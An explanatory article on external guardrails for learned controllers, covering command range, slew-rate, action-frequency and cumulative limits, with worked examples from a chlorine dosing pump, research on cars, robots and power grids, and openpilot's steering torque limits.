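# Limits on the inputs and outputs of learned models that control equipment, money or software

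## What is a guardrail around a learned model, and why is it kept separate?

A learned model is a program whose behaviour engineers fit to data or find by trial and error, instead of writing it rule by rule. Such models set valves, steer vehicles, dose drugs, place orders on exchanges and call software tools. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can refuse, change or replace its inputs or outputs before they take effect. Most guardrails are simple, such as a maximum dose, a minimum gap between two orders, or a rule that discards readings no working sensor could produce. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, defines guardrails as mechanisms, independent of the model, that enforce constraints while the system runs.

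### The control loop

In a waterworks, for example, a dosing pump injects chlorine solution into water on its way to a town. Sensors measure the water's flow, temperature and remaining chlorine. An input check tests these readings, for instance whether the flow figure is recent and within the meter's range. The learned model takes the readings that pass and outputs a command, such as a pump rate of 6 litres an hour. An output check compares the command with the limits. The actuator, the device that carries out the command, is the pump. The new dose changes the water that the sensors measure next, so one bad command alters the readings on which the next command depends.

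Often the model outputs a setpoint rather than driving the actuator directly. A setpoint is a target value, such as half a milligram of chlorine per litre, and a lower-level controller adjusts the pump rate until the water matches it. Engineers can then limit the setpoint, the pump rate, or both.

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues built such a loop on a one-tenth-scale model car. One of their learned controllers reads distances from a laser scanner and outputs a steering angle. The software limits the distances to between 0 and 10 metres and the steering angle to 34 degrees either way.

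The main kinds of limit look like this at an imagined dosing pump:

| Term | Meaning | At the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | The smallest and largest value a single command may take | 0 to 10 litres an hour |
| Slew-rate limit | The largest change allowed from one command to the next, or per second | Half a litre an hour, up or down, at each command |
| Action-frequency limit | The largest number of actions allowed in a period, or the shortest allowed gap between them | 20 changes of rate an hour |
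| Cumulative limit | A cap on the total effect of many actions over a period | 150 litres of solution a day |
| Hard limit | A limit that the user cannot override | The 10-litre maximum |
| Soft limit | A limit that produces a warning and that the user can override | A warning above 8 litres an hour |
| Fixed limit | A limit that holds in every situation | 10 litres an hour, day and night |
| Context-dependent limit | A limit that the checker recomputes from the current state | A maximum that falls when less water is flowing |

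One limit can rarely replace another. A pump running at 10 litres an hour stays within its permitted range, but it would deliver 240 litres in a day. A cumulative limit of 150 litres stops it after 15 hours.

When a command breaks a limit, the checker needs a rule for what to send instead. Clipping replaces a value outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range, so if the range is 0 to 10, 14 becomes 10. It treats each number separately, so it can't enforce a limit on a combination of numbers. Suppose two pumps feed one pipe, each with a range of 0 to 10, and their combined rate may not exceed 10. Clipping leaves commands of 8 and 6 unchanged, even though they add up to 14. Projection replaces a forbidden combination with the closest allowed one, which here is 6 and 4.

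A system can be within its limits now and still be unable to avoid harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has hit nothing yet but cannot brake in time. The paper distinguishes states that break no rule now from the safe set, which contains the states from which some available action can still avoid harm. In its simplest version, with braking strength set to one unit, the car is in the safe set as long as the square of its speed is no more than twice its distance from the wall. Similarly, at a waterworks, the chlorine reading at the edge of town can be normal while an overdose is already in the pipe beyond the last valve.

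A safety filter is a guardrail that computes which commands keep the system in the safe set and changes any that would not. A backup controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the guardrail refuses the model's command. At the waterworks, the backup controller might inject a fixed amount of chlorine per cubic metre of water.

### Why good averages do not bound the worst output

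A waterworks could test its model against a year of records, find a small average error, and still know little about the largest dose the model might output tomorrow. With a conventional program, an engineer can trace a written requirement ("never above 10 litres an hour") to the lines of code that enforce it. A neural network has numerical weights instead of such lines, and Musau and colleagues note that there may be millions or even billions of them. They add that most methods for formally analysing such networks had not scaled to real applications when they wrote.

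Research on power grids shows how far average test results can understate a neural network's worst errors. Grid operators solve a large optimisation problem to choose the output of each generator, and researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answer quickly. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) reported satisfactory averages on test data, then computed the worst violation of the grid's physical limits that each network could produce for any permitted input. This worst case was on average about 255 times larger than the test-set average. It was also 6.7 times larger, on average, than the worst violation among all the training and test samples, and 32.7 times larger in one instance, so searching the samples did not reveal the worst case.

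Averaging can also hide serious errors. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* that when an error measure sums over a whole grid, a surplus at one point cancels a shortage at another, so the total doesn't show a serious local error.

More recent work shows the same weakness in models that act repeatedly. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched for conditions in which learned controllers of computer networks do badly although a good result is possible. They scored each sequence of network conditions *e* by its regret:

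*R*(*e*) = *J*(best available policy, *e*) − *J*(learned controller, *e*)

*J* is the total reward a controller is expected to collect under those conditions. If the network is so poor that every method fails, both terms are low and the regret is small, so high regret means the failure was avoidable. Nobody can compute the perfect policy, so the researchers used the best of a set of established hand-written methods instead.

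They tested three learned controllers, for video streaming, congestion control and the sharing of jobs among servers. Under some conditions, each lost between 43% and 64% of the achievable performance. The congestion controller, Sage, had performed well on average, but on a fast link with occasional packet loss it cut its sending rate so sharply that its throughput was 94% below that of BBR, a conventional method. These failures endangered nobody, but a test that misses a 94% shortfall in throughput could as easily miss a dangerous error, such as an overdose.

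Even a perfect test describes the plant only as it was on the day of the test. Pumps wear, sensors foul and river water changes with the season. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, official guidance from several governments, lists process model drift over time among the risks of industrial AI.

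### Why a small checker is different

Engineers can test a simple checker on every possible input, which they cannot do with the model. Suppose the pump accepts 4,096 different rates, and the checker applies a range limit and a slew-rate limit. Its output depends only on the requested rate and the previous rate, so there are about 16.8 million pairs, and a computer can try them all. Because the checker stores only the previous rate, those pairs also cover every possible sequence of commands. Sage, by comparison, reads 69 numbers at each step. Even if each number had only ten levels, there would be 10⁶⁹ combinations for a single step, and more for sequences of steps. Exhaustive testing becomes harder as the checker grows. Adding one more input with 4,096 levels, such as water flow, raises the pump's count to about 69 billion.

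Nuclear regulation has a strict version of this standard, written for conventional digital equipment rather than learned models. *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to review control systems, acknowledges that only a few digital control systems, those with relatively simple designs, can be fully tested. To rule out hidden design defects by testing alone, an applicant must test every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of operating mode.

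A checker is also easier to verify because it has a narrower job. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a function that takes the system's state and the main controller's desired command and returns the actual command. The actual command must keep the system safe and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the desired one. The checker does not have to run the plant well. It also does not depend on the main controller's internal workings, so engineers need not verify it again each time they change that controller.

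In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A conventional automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It relied on the aircraft's path and needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying. That independence also makes the design attractive for learned models, which developers may retrain every few weeks.

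Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails when the real system differs significantly from the mathematical model behind the checker, and that using a checker doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft, argues that a common way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that the separation depends on.

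### The older practice of wrapping

Guardrails were used in heavy industry before they were put around learned models. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a briefing that the International Society of Automation published in April 2025 but did not adopt as an official position, traces the idea to nuclear plants in the 1990s. Engineers replacing analogue circuits with digital ones realised that the new software was too large for formal methods, which prove mathematically what a program will do. Some put the limit at about 20,000 lines of code. For certain systems where a failure would be catastrophic, engineers therefore wrapped the complex digital device in a simple logic-based one that they could test completely. Standard equipment could then run with all its features under what the briefing calls an "operational umbrella".

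Tim Roxey, whose research the briefing draws on, described an extreme form of this in his slides *Losing Faith in the Modern World* (2019). It is a device that protects against attacks in which an intruder briefly disconnects a generator from the grid, lets it fall out of step and reconnects it, wrecking the machine. The device, which Roxey calls "just pure circuits", is also conventional equipment and has no program, operating system or network connection.

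The briefing distinguishes generative AI, such as chatbots, from other machine learning. In the most critical systems, it would let generative AI advise an operator but never act alone, because the same input can produce different outputs. It would let other machine learning act autonomously in those systems, on the grounds that such models can be deterministic.

Determinism alone does not distinguish a guardrail from a learned model. A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and a neural network with fixed weights can meet that definition yet still produce a terrible output for an input nobody tried. A guardrail can be trusted when it is both deterministic and small enough to test completely. Learned models large enough to be worth deploying can seldom be tested completely.

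### Training, human approval and emergency shutdown

Developers can also train a model to respect limits. A common method adds a penalty to the training score equal to the square of any excess over a limit. Giraud and colleagues use such penalties but state that the penalties give no formal guarantee, because they discourage violations without ruling them out. Retraining a model on known failures can make it worse in other conditions. When Hè and colleagues retrained the controller Sage on difficult conditions, it recovered only part of the lost throughput and got worse on ordinary traffic. External rules that intervened only in recognisably risky states closed 79% to 85% of the worst gaps across the three controllers in the first round.

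However, the case for training limits into the model is stronger than it used to be. Giraud and colleagues trained their networks with a computed bound on the worst violation as well as penalties, and obtained certified bounds for every operating constraint on test grids with up to 793 connection points. But their networks turn one list of electricity demands into one list of settings. Hè and colleagues judged formal verification impractical for their own case, where each action changes the next observation.

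Human approval puts a person's judgement between the model and the actuator. The briefing's term for this person is the "command broker". One of its invented scenarios shows how approval differs from a guardrail. An operator follows an AI assistant's advice and raises the load allowed at an electric-car charging station. The forecast behind the advice is wrong, and the power line feeding the station overloads and disconnects. A person had approved the command, but no software had checked it against live grid data, a check the briefing lists among the missing protections. Approval also takes time. In the F-16 incident, an instructor watching from another aircraft had already called "recover" twice, and the automatic system acted just as he made his third call.

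An emergency shutdown system monitors the state of the plant, not individual commands. At the waterworks it might be a separate chlorine sensor wired to a relay that cuts the pump's power. The guardrail trims commands many times a day while the process continues, whereas a shutdown ends normal operation and should be rare. Engineers keep the two separate so that one fault cannot disable both. If both relied on the same flow meter, a single false reading could cause errors in both. US nuclear rules, which the NRC guidance cites, limit the connections between control and protection systems for this reason.

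### What a guardrail needs

Any guardrail needs a quantity it can measure, a threshold and a safe response. The quantity is often a stand-in for the harm itself. No instrument at the pump measures whether the water will make somebody ill, so the check uses chlorine and flow, and it protects people only as far as those two track the harm. Musau and colleagues use the set of positions the car could reach within a short time as the quantity, and any overlap between that set and a wall or a traffic cone as the threshold. They had trained their reinforcement-learning controllers on a track with no obstacles, so the models had learned nothing about cones, but the checker needed only the cones' positions.

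A threshold set too low blocks the large dose that dirty water needs after a storm, and one set too high lets an overdose through. The response can be the hardest of the three to choose, because stopping is not always safe. If a dosing pump stops, untreated water flows to the town. A car can usually brake to a halt, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path as its safe option.

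## How is the size of a single command limited?

Someone has to choose the minimum and maximum for every range limit. Both matter at the dosing pump, because water with too little chlorine can carry disease and too much chlorine can make people ill.

### Where the numbers come from

The easiest limits to find are the equipment ratings. In *Safe Sliding Mode Control for Marine Vessels Using High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Syntakas and Vlachos (2025) simulated a 425-tonne floating platform under a conventional controller, not a learned one. Each of its three thrusters can push with up to 20 kilonewtons, so a larger command would be pointless. But a rating describes only what a machine can do without being damaged, and a command within it can still be dangerous, as when an oversized pump poisons a town.

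Hazard analysis sets the limit by working backwards from the harm. Suppose dosing must never add more than 4 milligrams of chlorine to a litre of water, the pump injects a solution with 100 grams of chlorine per litre, and the flow of water never drops below 250 cubic metres an hour. At that lowest flow, 4 milligrams per litre comes to 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour, or 10 litres of solution, and that is the pump's upper limit. When the flow doubles, pumping at that rate adds only 2 milligrams per litre, so a fixed limit is stricter than it needs to be for much of the day. Some designs therefore recompute the limit from the measured flow.

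Legal caps usually apply to a result, such as a vehicle's speed or the concentration of a chemical, so engineers have to convert them into limits on commands. A command that keeps the result under the cap can still be unsafe, such as one that makes a car drive at the speed limit in fog.

Limits can also come from records of past operation. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained models to drive simulated cars and limited the cars' acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They took two sets of limits from earlier research. The "aggressive" set reflects the extremes observed in human driving, and the tighter "normal" set reflects what seated passengers find acceptable.

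Past records contain few emergencies. Five years of data without a severe storm, for example, will understate the largest dose a waterworks may need. A learned model may also use the range differently from the people who produced the records. Under the aggressive limits, one of the driving models spent about 74% of its driving time accelerating forward or braking harder than the normal limits allow, which was extreme for human drivers. Before copying a limit from the rare peaks in a log, an engineer should ask whether that value would be acceptable all day.

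Finally, a command can be limited to what a human could still correct. Suppose a lane-keeping system steers the wrong way and gives the car a sideways acceleration *a*. The driver takes *T* seconds to react and then steers back equally hard. The car drifts by ½*aT*² before the driver reacts and by the same distance again before the sideways motion stops, so the total drift is *aT*². With 0.9 metres to spare and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the largest acceptable acceleration is 0.9 / 1.5², or 0.4 metres per second squared. If the driver needs 3 seconds, it falls to 0.1, so the limit depends heavily on how attentive the driver is assumed to be.

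When these sources give different limits, the safe choice is the lowest maximum and the highest minimum. If that minimum exceeds that maximum, no fixed range will work, and the designers have to change the plant or how it operates.

### What happens to a forbidden command

A command might have two numbers, such as the sideways and forward movement of a robot's hand, each with an allowed range of −1 to 1. In this example, the model outputs (2, 0.5).

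| Method | What the guardrail does | Result for (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Discards the command | No new command |
| Clipping | Moves each number to the nearest end of its own range | (1, 0.5) |
| Scaling | Multiplies all the numbers by the same factor until they fit | (1, 0.25) |
| Projection | Finds the closest allowed combination | (1, 0.5) |
| Replacement | Sends a default command or one from a backup controller | For example (0, 0) |
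| Masking | Removes forbidden options before the model chooses | The model cannot output it |

Clipping and projection agree here because the only limits are separate ranges.

Clipping changes the direction of the movement: its angle to the first axis grows from 14 to 27 degrees. Scaling halves both numbers and keeps the angle at 14 degrees, which suits a hand that has to follow a line. Scaling works badly when a command combines unrelated quantities. If one command contains both steering and braking, scaling it down because the steering is too sharp also weakens the braking. Scaling also moves every number closer to zero, so it can take a value below a required minimum, such as the lowest dose that still disinfects the water.

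Rejecting a command makes sense when no similar command could sensibly replace it. For example, there is no value halfway between opening a valve and starting a pump. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when a model picks from a list of separate options, it may be impossible to define a distance between them.

Rejection also suits values far above the limit. If the limit is 10 litres an hour and the model requests 1,000, the request almost certainly comes from a fault, but clipping would still send the maximum dose. A checker can clip small excesses and reject large ones. The designer still has to decide what the actuator does after a rejection, since a pump may keep running at its previous rate.

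Krasowski and colleagues distinguish between replacing a command with one from a fail-safe controller and replacing it with a random draw from the commands that the checker has verified as safe. The random draw helps a model explore its options during training, though it seems an odd choice for a working plant. In their benchmark, replacement did best on average across five learning algorithms, but the tasks were small ones, balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated drone.

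The default command can also be the model's own uncorrected output. In *SpikeWorld* (2026), software estimates how a disturbance is distorting a robot's movements and corrects the learned model's command accordingly. The software may change each number in the command by at most 0.05. If the corrected command falls outside the range of −1 to 1, the software sends the uncorrected one. An earlier version without the 0.05 cap reduced the overall prediction error but failed a test of its commands that the researchers had set in advance.

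### Removing options before the model chooses

Masking is simplest when the model picks from a list. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three valve positions, and the checker forbids the first. The mask sets the first probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, so they become 60% and 40%.

For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the model's whole output range to fit the allowed one. If the model outputs values from −1 to 1 and the allowed range is −0.5 to 0.5, then 0.8 becomes 0.4. An output of 0.4 becomes 0.2, even though it was already within the limit and clipping would have left it unchanged.

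Rescaling a model's options to fit a limit can preserve choices that clipping would remove. In the driving study by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, models choose from a grid of seven accelerations and thirteen steering rates, and at high speed the comfort limits permit only a narrow band of steering. Suppose the steering rates are the whole numbers from −6 to 6 and the limit is 1 either way. Clipping would turn all six negative options into −1 and all six positive ones into 1, leaving only three distinct steering rates. The study instead spreads all thirteen options across the permitted band at every step. Because the same option then means a different steering rate at different speeds, the model also receives the current limits as inputs.

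Respacing the options had little measured benefit over clipping. Under the aggressive limits, 96.89% of cars reached their goals with respaced options and 96.77% with clipping, and collision rates were almost equal. Under the normal limits, slightly more cars reached their goals with respaced options, but the collision rate was also higher, at 2.27% compared with 2.12% for clipping.

Masking enforces the limit before the model produces its output, so a fault in the software between the model and the actuator can still result in a command outside the limit. A range check at the actuator catches such commands and takes very little computation.

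### Limits on combinations

Many limits apply to several numbers at once, such as the total from two pumps or the combined load on a power line. If the limit is a weighted sum, engineers can write it as *b*·*u* ≤ *c*. Here *u* is the command, *b* holds the weights, *c* is the cap, and *b*·*u* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The closest allowed command is

*u*\* = *u* − max(0, *b*·*u* − *c*) *b* / |*b*|²

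where |*b*|² is the sum of the squared weights. The term *b*·*u* − *c* is the excess over the cap. If there is no excess, the maximum is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the shortest way back to the boundary runs at right angles to it, along *b*, and dividing by |*b*|² gives a step of exactly the right length. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, prove the formula for a robot arm and use it to correct the motor torques that a learned model requests.

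For the same command (2, 0.5), with weights *b* = (1, 1) and a cap of *c* = 1.5, the sum is 2.5, which exceeds the cap by 1. Since |*b*|² is 2, the formula subtracts 0.5 from each number and gives (1.5, 0). The sum now equals the cap, but the first number still exceeds its own limit of 1.

Clipping that result gives (1, 0), which satisfies every limit but is not the closest allowed command. Clipping the original command first gives (1, 0.5), which is closer to the original and meets the cap of 1.5 exactly. Clipping first does not always find the closest allowed command either. If the cap is 1 instead of 1.5, clipping and then projecting gives (0.75, 0.25), while the closest allowed command is (1, 0).

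Guaranteeing the closest command that meets every limit requires solving all the constraints together, which takes more computing at every step. Syntakas and Vlachos wanted a method that a small vessel's onboard computer could run easily, so their filter clips the command to the thruster limits, moves it towards satisfying each combined constraint, clips it again and repeats. After a few passes, the command meets every limit to within a set tolerance.

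This works only if some command satisfies all the limits. For example, no command does if it consists of two numbers that may each be at most 1 but must add up to at least 3.

The formula also fails when every weight in *b* is zero. The command then has no effect on the constrained quantity, so either every command is acceptable or none is. Cirrincione and Fagiolini show that such states are not isolated for their robot arm, and that their guarantee holds only if the arm's own motion satisfies the constraint there. Very small weights also cause problems. The length of the correction is the excess divided by |*b*|, so the correction becomes very large and may exceed what the motors can deliver.

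Even the closest allowed command may be a poor choice. In Section 1, the requested rates for two pumps were 8 and 6 litres an hour under a combined limit of 10, and projection cut them to 6 and 4. Weighting the squared change to the first pump four times as heavily gives 7.2 and 2.8 instead. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, choose such weights from an estimate of how strongly each part of the command affects long-term performance. In simulations, their filter kept a drone safe and lost less performance than plain projection. Bad weights cannot make the result unsafe, because the program still picks only from allowed commands.

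When the numbers in a command have different units, a designer has to choose how to weight them. For example, a program cannot find the closest allowed robot movement until the designer decides how many millimetres count as much as one degree.

Projection also turns many different requests into the same command. For example, under the cap of 1.5, both (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5) become (1.5, 0). *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". It matters mainly in training, where the model gets the same reward for both requests.

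### A robot at double speed

Robots that learn from human demonstrations also learn the demonstrators' pace. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that changes this pace without retraining the robot's model. The model outputs short sequences of movements. Each movement has three numbers for shifting the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. To speed up the robot, the software skips some movements and enlarges the rest, leaving the gripper number unchanged. It enlarges them less when successive movements point in different directions, which tends to happen while the robot grasps or places something. The researchers tested the software with three kinds of learned model on 50 simulated tasks, and on four tasks with a real robot arm.

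The simulator's controller clips each number in an action to the range of −1 to 1, where 1 means a shift of 5 centimetres or a rotation of half a radian (about 29 degrees). At normal speed, the clipping rarely had any effect. At a fixed double-speed setting, 59.7% of actions had at least one number outside the range.

Clipping those actions would have changed the direction of the robot's movement. For example, a command to move 70 millimetres forward and 30 down would become 50 forward and 30 down, so the hand would descend at 31 degrees instead of 23 and stop short of the commanded position.

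Hu and colleagues therefore widened the range to between −4 and 4, keeping the distance per unit the same. The largest number they then saw at double speed was 1.52. They used the wider range in every simulated run at a changed speed, so the 59.7% is how often the old limit would have taken effect and doesn't measure how many tasks would have failed because of it.

Their results also suggest that shrinking a command can do harm. In one comparison on the real robot, a simpler method slowed the arm to a fifth of its normal speed by splitting each movement into smaller ones in the same direction. It succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 93.8% at normal speed. The researchers attribute the drop to smaller steps producing sequences of observations unlike those in the training data. A guardrail that scales down many commands in a row could have a similar effect.

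### Tight and loose ranges

The driving study gives a rough price for tightening a range. These are its results without limits and with the respaced options under each set of limits:

| Limits | Cars reaching their goal | Cars colliding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% |
| Aggressive | 96.89% | 1.65% |
| Normal | 92.73% | 2.27% |

The unlimited cars exceeded even the aggressive limits on more than a quarter of their steps, often by braking and swerving at the last moment in ways no passenger would accept. Some of their advantage would disappear in a real car, so the results don't show that they were the safest.

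The difference between the aggressive and normal limits is harder to dismiss, because human drivers do brake beyond the normal range. Rothenhäusler and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to weaker emergency braking and acceleration. Most passengers would prefer a hard stop to a crash, so a comfort limit should not restrict the brakes in an emergency. Both sets of limits allow stronger braking than acceleration, but the normal set was still too tight in this simulation.

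A loose range alters fewer commands, including fewer dangerous ones. The widened range in the robot simulator would allow a 20-centimetre jump in a single step, which is tolerable only because a simulated arm cannot injure anyone. On the real robot, the limits were 35 millimetres and 60 milliradians per step, at 30 steps a second, which would still allow the hand to travel at just over a metre a second. No command reached these limits during the tests, so they did not affect performance, but the tests provide no evidence that they would prevent an injury.

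Engineers can test whether a proposed range is too narrow by running recorded commands through it and counting how many it would have changed. They can test whether it is too wide by simulating the worst command it still allows. If the range changes many ordinary commands and its worst case is still dangerous, no single fixed range will be both safe and wide enough for ordinary use.

### Why limiting a setpoint is not enough

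If a waterworks limits its learned model to chlorine setpoints of at most 1 milligram per litre, the water can still contain more. If the chlorine sensor shows half the true value, the lower-level controller will keep adding chlorine until the sensor reads 1 milligram per litre and the water contains 2. Delay can also cause overdosing. If the sensor is ten minutes downstream, a badly tuned controller may keep raising the dose before the added chlorine reaches the sensor. By the time the reading reaches the target, the pipe already contains ten minutes' worth of overdosed water.

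A separate limit on the pump rate restricts the damage from both faults. With the earlier figures, a pump limited to 10 litres an hour adds at most 4 milligrams per litre, whatever the sensor shows. This assumes a flow of 250 cubic metres an hour. If a closed valve cuts the flow to 50 cubic metres an hour, the same pump rate adds 20 milligrams per litre.

A fixed limit on a car's steering angle does not usefully limit the sideways acceleration that passengers feel, because the same angle produces more acceleration at higher speeds. In the simplified vehicle model that Rothenhäusler and colleagues use, sideways acceleration is roughly *v*² tan(*δ*) / *L*, where *v* is the speed, *δ* the angle of the front wheels and *L* the distance between the axles. If the axles are 2.7 metres apart, a wheel angle of one degree produces about 0.65 metres per second squared at 10 metres a second and about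 5.8, nine times as much, at 30 metres a second.

For that reason the researchers judged their cars by their actual motion. When they recomputed the permitted commands at each step, the cars exceeded a jerk limit by at most 0.26%, and only in cases such as the steering reaching its mechanical stop. This close agreement is expected, because the limits and the simulator use the same car model, in which the tyres never slip. Tyres do slip on an icy road, so a guardrail in a real car also has to compare the measured acceleration with the limit.

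## How are the speed, frequency and running total of actions limited?

A range limit applies to one command at a time. A dosing pump that switched between 0 and 10 litres an hour every second would soon break without ever leaving its permitted range. Designers restrict sequences of commands with a slew-rate limit, a minimum gap between actions, a cap on actions per period and a cumulative limit. All four require the checker to store some record of the commands it has already allowed.

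### How fast a command may change

Sudden changes can damage equipment. If a valve shuts abruptly at the end of a long pipe, the water sends a pressure wave back along the pipe. Stopping water that flows at 1 metre a second raises the pressure by about 10 bar, which can burst a weak joint. The wave travels at roughly 1,000 metres a second, so in a pipe 1 kilometre long it returns to the valve after about 2 seconds. Closing the valve over a much longer time produces a much smaller rise, so an engineer can base the slew-rate limit on the wave's return time.

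The checker enforces the limit by clipping each request to a band around the previous command. If the pump is running at 2 litres an hour and each command can change that by at most half a litre an hour, repeated requests for 8 are clipped to 2.5, then 3, and so on, and the pump reaches 8 after 12 commands. The band has to follow the last command sent, not the last one requested, because otherwise a second request for 8 would pass unclipped.

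A slew-rate limit also gives a supervisor, who may be a person or another program, time to intervene. The command can move at most the rate limit multiplied by the time the supervisor needs to notice, decide and act. At 2 units a second and 3 seconds, that is 6 units. The harm may grow faster than the command does. If the command is a flow, the surplus delivered in that time can reach ½ × 2 × 3², or 9 units, and doubling the response time quadruples the surplus. Without a supervisor, the command can still reach the end of its range, only a little later.

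A limit on the change per command restricts the change per second only if the number of commands per second is also limited. If each command can change a pump's rate by at most half a litre an hour, the rate changes slowly at one command a minute. But if a software fault sends 100 commands a second, the pump could go from 0 to 10 litres an hour in a fifth of a second. A checker can prevent this by limiting the change over a period of time, or by limiting how often the model may act.

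### How often a model may act

A minimum time between actions protects equipment that wears out through switching. The motor of a cooling plant's compressor draws several times its normal current when it starts, and the resulting heat needs time to escape. Cooling plants therefore commonly make a compressor wait a few minutes before it restarts. Without that rule, a learned model could switch the compressor on or off at every new temperature reading for a small energy saving.

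A minimum gap between actions also delays urgent ones. If a model opens a valve by mistake, a three-minute gap postpones the command to close it. Designers can exempt commands that move the equipment towards a safe state, if they know which state is safe.

A cap on actions per period is better suited to stopping runaway repetition, as when a program repeats an action because it never received confirmation that the first attempt worked. If the count resets on the hour, a faulty program capped at 20 changes an hour could make 20 changes at 9:59 and 20 more at 10:00. A rolling count of the last 60 minutes prevents this, but the checker then has to store the time of every recent action.

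A token bucket needs only two stored numbers, the current count of tokens and the time of the last update. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per unit of time until it is full. Each action uses up one token, and when there are none left the checker refuses the action or makes it wait. Over any period *T*, the bucket starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rT*, so

number of actions ≤ *b* + *rT*

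If a token bucket gains one token a minute and holds at most 5, the model can act up to 5 + 60 = 65 times in an hour. To keep the total to 60 in any hour, the designer has to cut the refill rate to 55 tokens an hour. Requiring a one-minute gap between actions gives almost the same hourly total, but it prevents the model from taking five actions at once after a quiet spell, which the bucket allows.

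This bound holds whatever the model outputs, as long as every action draws on the same bucket. Two copies of the checker with separate buckets allow twice as many actions. A checker that restarts with a full bucket gives the model up to *b* extra actions each time, so it must save the count across restarts. Stock exchanges throttle orders in similar ways (Section 9), and developers do the same with software agents' tool calls (Section 8).

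### The running total

Small, well-spaced actions can still add up to harm. An engineer can turn a token bucket into a cumulative limit by making larger actions use proportionally more tokens. At the waterworks, each token might stand for a litre of chlorine solution. A bucket that holds 30 tokens and refills at 5 an hour would then allow at most 30 + 120 = 150 litres in any 24 hours, the same daily total as in Section 1.

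The bucket limits a runaway pump sooner than a daily count does. If the count resets at midnight, a pump that starts at nine in the morning can run at its full 10 litres an hour for 30 hours, delivering 150 litres before midnight and 150 after. With the bucket, a pump running at full rate uses up the reserve after 6 hours and must then slow to 5 litres an hour.

An allowance should refill only as fast as the harm fades. Chlorine leaves a pipe with the water, so a waterworks can restore its chlorine allowance within a day. Metal fatigue is permanent, so an allowance of stress cycles should never refill, and the part needs replacing when the allowance runs out.

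### Lane keeping in openpilot

Openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, steers, accelerates and brakes ordinary cars under a driver's supervision. A neural network works out a path from camera images. The resulting commands pass through the panda, a small device with its own processor that connects openpilot to the car's internal network. The panda's vehicle-specific safety code is now in the public opendbc repository.

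*Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation, sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai post, none of this functional safety depends on the neural network. The post invites users to experiment with the models as long as they don't change the panda code or the driver monitoring. The documentation requires anyone who changes the safety code in their own version to keep all the safety tests and pass them.

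For General Motors cars, openpilot's published settings cap the steering torque at 3 newton metres and set the command rate at about 33 a second. Each command can raise the torque by at most 0.1 newton metres or lower it by at most 0.15. The torque therefore takes at least 0.9 seconds to rise from zero to the cap and at least 0.6 seconds to fall back to zero.

The cap also falls when the driver steers the other way:

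largest torque = 3 − 4 × (driver's opposing torque − 0.65)

The first 0.65 newton metres of the driver's torque have no effect, so a hand resting on the wheel does not disturb the steering. When the driver applies 1 newton metre, the cap on the system's torque is 1.6 newton metres, and it reaches zero when the driver applies 1.4. A driver can therefore override the system with less than half of the system's maximum torque. The slew-rate limit still applies as the system releases the wheel, so the release can take the full 0.6 seconds. Pressing the brake immediately withdraws openpilot's permission to send control messages.

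According to its documentation, openpilot observes two international standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, and under their sideways limits a car at maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to drift 1 metre. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, limits lane-keeping systems in passenger cars to a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and a sideways jerk, averaged over half a second, of 5 metres per second cubed. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in a catalogue of driving measures, gives the regulation's jerk limit as 0.5 g per second, which is nearly the same. If a car's sideways acceleration rises steadily at the UN jerk limit until it reaches the acceleration limit, the car drifts its first metre in about 1.1 seconds, close to openpilot's figure.

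Torque is hard to convert into jerk because the same torque turns the wheels by different amounts at different speeds. Some Toyota models accept a steering angle instead, which is easier to convert. According to estimates in the comments of openpilot's code, its angle limits allow a jerk of about 2.0 at 75 miles an hour when steering away from the centre and 3.5 when steering back. If the looser low-speed limits applied at 75 miles an hour, the figures would be 4.0 and 4.9, still just under the UN limit.

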